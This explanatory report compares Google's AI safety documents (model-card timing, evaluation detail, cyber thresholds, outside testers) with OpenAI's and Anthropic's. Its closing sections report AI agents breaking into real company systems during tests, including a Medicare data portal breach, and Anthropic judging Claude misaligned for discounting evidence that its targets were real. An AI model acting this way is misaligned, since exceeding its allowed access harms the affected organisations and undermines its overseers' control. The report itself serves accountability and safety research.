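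The index panel's and SaferAI's criticisms of Google's framework are partly based on the same material. The panel's latest advice to Google, on a risk officer, an audit and measurable thresholds, corresponds to items on SaferAI's checklist, so it supports SaferAI's findings less than a separate investigation would.

However, the panel departed from SaferAI's results in July 2026, when it gave Google a C for its framework and Meta a C-. SaferAI had ranked Meta above Google in March. Both companies had new material for the panel to consider by July, which may explain the change. The panel's freedom to choose its own weights may also have contributed. The Future of Life Institute defends that freedom as a way for experts to stress what they consider most critical.

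Most of the index does not come from the other two projects. Safety Frameworks makes up a sixth of the overall grade, and AI Lab Watch's list is used for one of the four indicators in a section that makes up another sixth. But all three assessors rely mainly on the companies' own publications. If Google left an important test out of its reports, or described one too favourably, all three could make the same mistake.

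## How did Google's safety documents compare with OpenAI's and Anthropic's?

In 2025 Google published its documents for Gemini 2.5 Pro late and gave less detail about its chemical and biological tests than OpenAI and Anthropic did. By 2026 its model cards came out faster and covered more kinds of risk than OpenAI's. They were still shorter than its rivals' cards, and Google kept more control over how the public learned what its outside testers had found.

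### The missing model card

Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card. It still had not published one on 9 April, when *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) described the omission as an apparent breach of the company's promises. A week earlier, a Google spokesperson had told Nolan and Kahn that the company had tested the model before release and that the documents were coming. The spokesperson did not answer when asked whether the British or American government institutes had tested it, although Google had given the British institute earlier Gemini models.

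Google published a short model card on 16 April, about three weeks after the launch. Fortune reported that an AI governance expert found it "meager". Google updated the card in May and issued a fuller report on 27 June, three months after the launch.

Critics said that Google had broken the commitments it made at the White House in 2023 and in Seoul in 2024. Nolan and Kahn also cited a G7 code of conduct from October 2023, under which companies report publicly on what their models can and cannot do. UK parliamentarians later protested, and Google replied that the March release had been experimental.

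That reply doesn't fit well with the White House commitment, which Nolan and Kahn thought almost certainly covered Gemini 2.5 Pro. The reply is closer to Google's own policy. In the May version of the card, Google scheduled the detailed technical report for after the 2.5 series became generally available, so people could use a preview for months before the main safety evidence appeared. Because the commitments set no deadline, Google could still say by June that it had kept them. But a report three months late is of little use to someone deciding in April whether to rely on the model.

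OpenAI had similar lapses. It released its Deep Research model early in 2025 and published the system card weeks later. According to Fortune, it also published no safety report for GPT-4.1, saying the model was "not a frontier model". Nolan and Kahn also criticised Meta for a thin report on Llama 4, but gave no example of a late or missing report from Anthropic.

### Did later models have their documents at launch?

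Google has not repeated a delay of that length with its main Gemini models. It released the framework report for Gemini 3 Pro with the model. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page lists the date of each card's latest version: 18 November 2025 for Gemini 3 Pro, 19 February 2026 for 3.1 Pro, 19 May for 3.5 Flash and 21 July for 3.6 Flash. Each date falls in the month of the model's release, and the card's first version can't be any newer. This rules out a long delay, though it doesn't prove that every card was ready on launch day.

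Google released Gemini 4 Argon to some users before publishing its documents. Riley (2026) reported the limited release on 30 September in *Google's new frontier AI model Gemini 4 Argon goes to cybersecurity defenders first*. The latest version of the model card is dated 13 October, the same day that *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) presented Google's safety work on the model. The two-week gap matters less because the release was limited.

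The evidence on Argon's successor is incomplete. Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced the model in *Gemini 4 Carbon* on 28 October. Google's list of model cards had no entry for it in early November, but that was before its general release on 10 November.

Some of the documents that Google published promptly relied on older tests. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* cites the company's results for Gemini 3 Pro, on the grounds that Flash was less capable. Relying on older results is sensible for a weaker model but harder to defend for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is stronger than Gemini 3 Pro. Google did run new tests on Gemini 3.1 Pro, but referred readers to the Gemini 3 Pro framework report for more detail on the methods. In July 2026, Gemini 3 Pro was still the only model with a full safety report on Google DeepMind's frontier safety page.

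### What the 2025 reports left out

The closest comparison of the three companies' reporting dates from October 2025. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, examined the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They used STREAM, a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests that McCaslin and others had developed with experts from government, universities and AI companies. It has 28 criteria in six groups:

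- Threat relevance: which danger the test concerns, what result would confirm it or rule it out, and an example question.
- Test construction: the number and type of questions, and how the testers graded the answers.
- Elicitation: the exact version of the model, the safeguards active during the test, and the techniques used.
- Performance: typical or best scores, their uncertainty, and results under other conditions.
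- Baselines: how human experts did on the same test, or another point of comparison and the reason for choosing it.
- Interpretation: the overall conclusion, what evidence would overturn it, and how long staff had to consider the results before release.

Google did worst: its report met at most 5 of the 19 applicable criteria on any test, even counting those it met only in part. Anthropic's best result was 11 of 23. OpenAI met 11 of 20 on a test about laboratory protocols but only 8 of 22 on a set of long-form questions.

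Google's most important omission was a comparison with human performance. It compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, which showed that the model had improved but not whether it had become dangerous. Reed and colleagues added experts' scores from other publications and found that Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. This comparison is imperfect because the experts answered a harder version of the virology test than the model did. Even so, it would have been useful to readers, and Google could have included it by citing published figures.

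The Future of Life Institute was more generous about the same model. In its July 2025 grading sheet, *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the institute credited Google with some human baselines, though Reed and colleagues did not find any in Google's benchmark results. The institute still rated Anthropic's account as more detailed than Google's.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's reports also had gaps. OpenAI used an easier version of the virology test, on which o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%. When SecureBio, the test's developer, gave both models the harder version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, so the easier version had hidden an improvement. Anthropic reported results on 33 private questions about biological weapons without giving an example. Of the three companies, only Google gave confidence intervals for its virology score. None of them fully described its elicitation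 or stated what would prove its conclusions wrong.

For most tests, two of the three researchers scored the report separately, then all three settled any disagreements. They also invited the companies to object. Their study leaves out trials with human participants and red teaming, in which experts probe a model for dangerous answers. This omission may have hurt Google, which said it had also used open-ended red teaming. The researchers picked these three reports for their detail, and some other companies had published too little to compare, so Google ranked last among three of the better reports of that spring.

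### Did the results support the conclusions?

In AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (June 2025), Stein-Perlman found that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic usually failed to explain why a test result meant that the model was safe, above all for biological and cyber risks. A company can report a test in full and still leave out this explanation.

This analysis rated Google slightly better than its rivals on cyber attacks. Gemini's scores were low enough to suggest that the model was not dangerous, but Google did not give the thresholds at which it would have concluded otherwise. OpenAI also gave no threshold, although its Deep Research model had solved 70% of a set of professional-level hacking challenges. Anthropic wrote only that Claude Opus 4 did generally better than its predecessor on three simulated networks, and the predecessor had already passed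 two of them.

Stein-Perlman also argued that weak elicitation made the models look less capable than they were. Google first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, then about 0.72 after recalculating the score to allow the model several attempts. Anthropic scored one of its models at 0.21 on a set of research tasks where METR had got 0.51 from the same model. The difference between those two scores was far larger than the improvement Anthropic measured in the model's successor, which it scored at 0.24.

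Some of these examples are, as Stein-Perlman admitted, cherry-picked, because the companies disclosed too little for a systematic check.

### The same threshold in three documents

The Future of Life Institute compiled the three companies' cyber tests side by side for its July 2026 index. The tests covered Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which newer models have since replaced.

| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
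|---|---|---|---|
| Conclusion | Above Google's alert threshold, below its cyber CCL | "High" capability, below "Critical" | No decision under Anthropic's framework; about as capable as Opus 4.6 |
| Reason | Better than Gemini 3 Pro, but not by enough to reach the CCL | Could not build complete working attacks on well-defended real targets by itself | Similar to Opus 4.6 on one large test; well below Claude Mythos Preview at attacking Firefox |
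| Main tests | 50 skill challenges, plus harder simulations of whole attacks | Hacking contests, known flaws in web software, 15 simulated networks, open-ended search for new flaws | 35 hacking challenges, 1,507 tasks on known flaws, attacks on Firefox |
| Elicitation | With and without Deep Think, a mode with more computing time; command line, scripts and web search | Up to 12 attempts in the contests; hacking tools; a version with fewer refusals for outside testers | Default effort, no extended thinking, but a tool for reasoning between steps |
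| Pages on cyber | 1 in the card, 3 in the Gemini 3 Pro framework report | 7 | 5 |

Google connected its result to a threshold in its own framework, which Anthropic did not do for cyber risk, but Google's explanation almost repeats its conclusion. OpenAI named a specific task that its model failed, so a reader can check whether the next model still fails it. Anthropic published a score of 96% on one set of hacking challenges and acknowledged that such tests had become too easy to be informative.

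The index panel judged Google "slightly behind" on the detail of its model cards. The evidence sheets show why, since they cite the same page of Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) for all five risk areas and cite the company's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) for the fuller account. The sheets also list comparisons with PhD-level experts for OpenAI's biological tests, but a comparison with what people can find on the web for Google's. The omission that Reed and colleagues noticed may therefore have persisted.

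Google covered some risks more fully than its rivals. It used an experiment with human participants to study whether Gemini 3.1 Pro could manipulate people's beliefs, while the sheets contain nothing on manipulation for GPT-5.5. Google also cited early results from a laboratory trial in which Panoplia Laboratories compared novices helped by AI models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, with novices who had only the internet. None of the three companies ran such a trial on the models in the table.

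Google's long October 2026 report on Argon has separate sections on the cyber threat models, the threshold assessment, elicitation and outside testing, and it lists the key assumptions behind Google's assessment of loss of control. The complaint about brevity no longer applies to Google's most detailed reporting. But length alone doesn't answer Stein-Perlman's objection, because a company must still say what result would have led it to the opposite conclusion.

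### Outside testers

When Google released Gemini 3 Pro, a critic in the newsletter thezvi asked why the company had not named the model's outside testers. Google has since named Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode, telling the Future of Life Institute in its survey answers for the July 2026 index that the three had tested for weapons, cyber, manipulation and loss-of-control risks. According to the evidence sheets, only the UK AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Opus 4.7 before release, so Google's outside testing was broader.

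OpenAI's safety documents went further than Google's or Anthropic's. Both OpenAI and Google gave testers at most three weeks of continuous access. Google switched off the filters around its model, but this does not remove the refusals that a model learns in training. OpenAI also offered versions trained without those refusals. One weakness was that OpenAI finished its outside tests only after its staff were already using the model widely.

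Google writes a high-level summary of its testers' findings and has the final say on what goes into its model card, while OpenAI and Anthropic let testers publish their own accounts after a company review. Google pays its testers and says that payment never depends on their conclusions. OpenAI offers to pay testers on the same terms, but some decline the money.

The panel noted that Google had "no formal audit" of its evaluations, and the institute found no independent review of this kind at any of the nine companies. Illinois will require large developers to hire outside auditors from 2028, who will check whether a company follows its framework but not whether its tests are good.

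Outsiders can sometimes test a company's reasoning without special access. In April 2026, for example, outside reviewers developed counter-arguments to Google's published argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro was incapable of harmful scheming.

Government testers have published more about the cyber abilities of OpenAI's and Anthropic's recent models than about those of Google's. Britain's AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that the two OpenAI models broke into its hardest simulated network in every completed run. The institute had disabled the models' cyber safeguards for the test. It published results for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April and expects to test other companies' models in future.

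### Incidents and embedded assessors

In 2026, models from all three companies broke into real systems. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models did so during tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. The company judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that the targets were real. Google confirmed that its models had also entered companies' systems during tests. The Indian Express (2026) reported three such companies in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI*.

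OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by mid-October, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). It has not always disclosed incidents promptly. One of its agents breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, but the government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

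Anthropic and OpenAI have also begun to let outside assessors work inside their companies. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Even so, in METR's November assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

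Google does not appear to have announced anything similar. Apollo Research has a permanent role at OpenAI, while its known work for Google consists of pre-release tests, which Google summarises.
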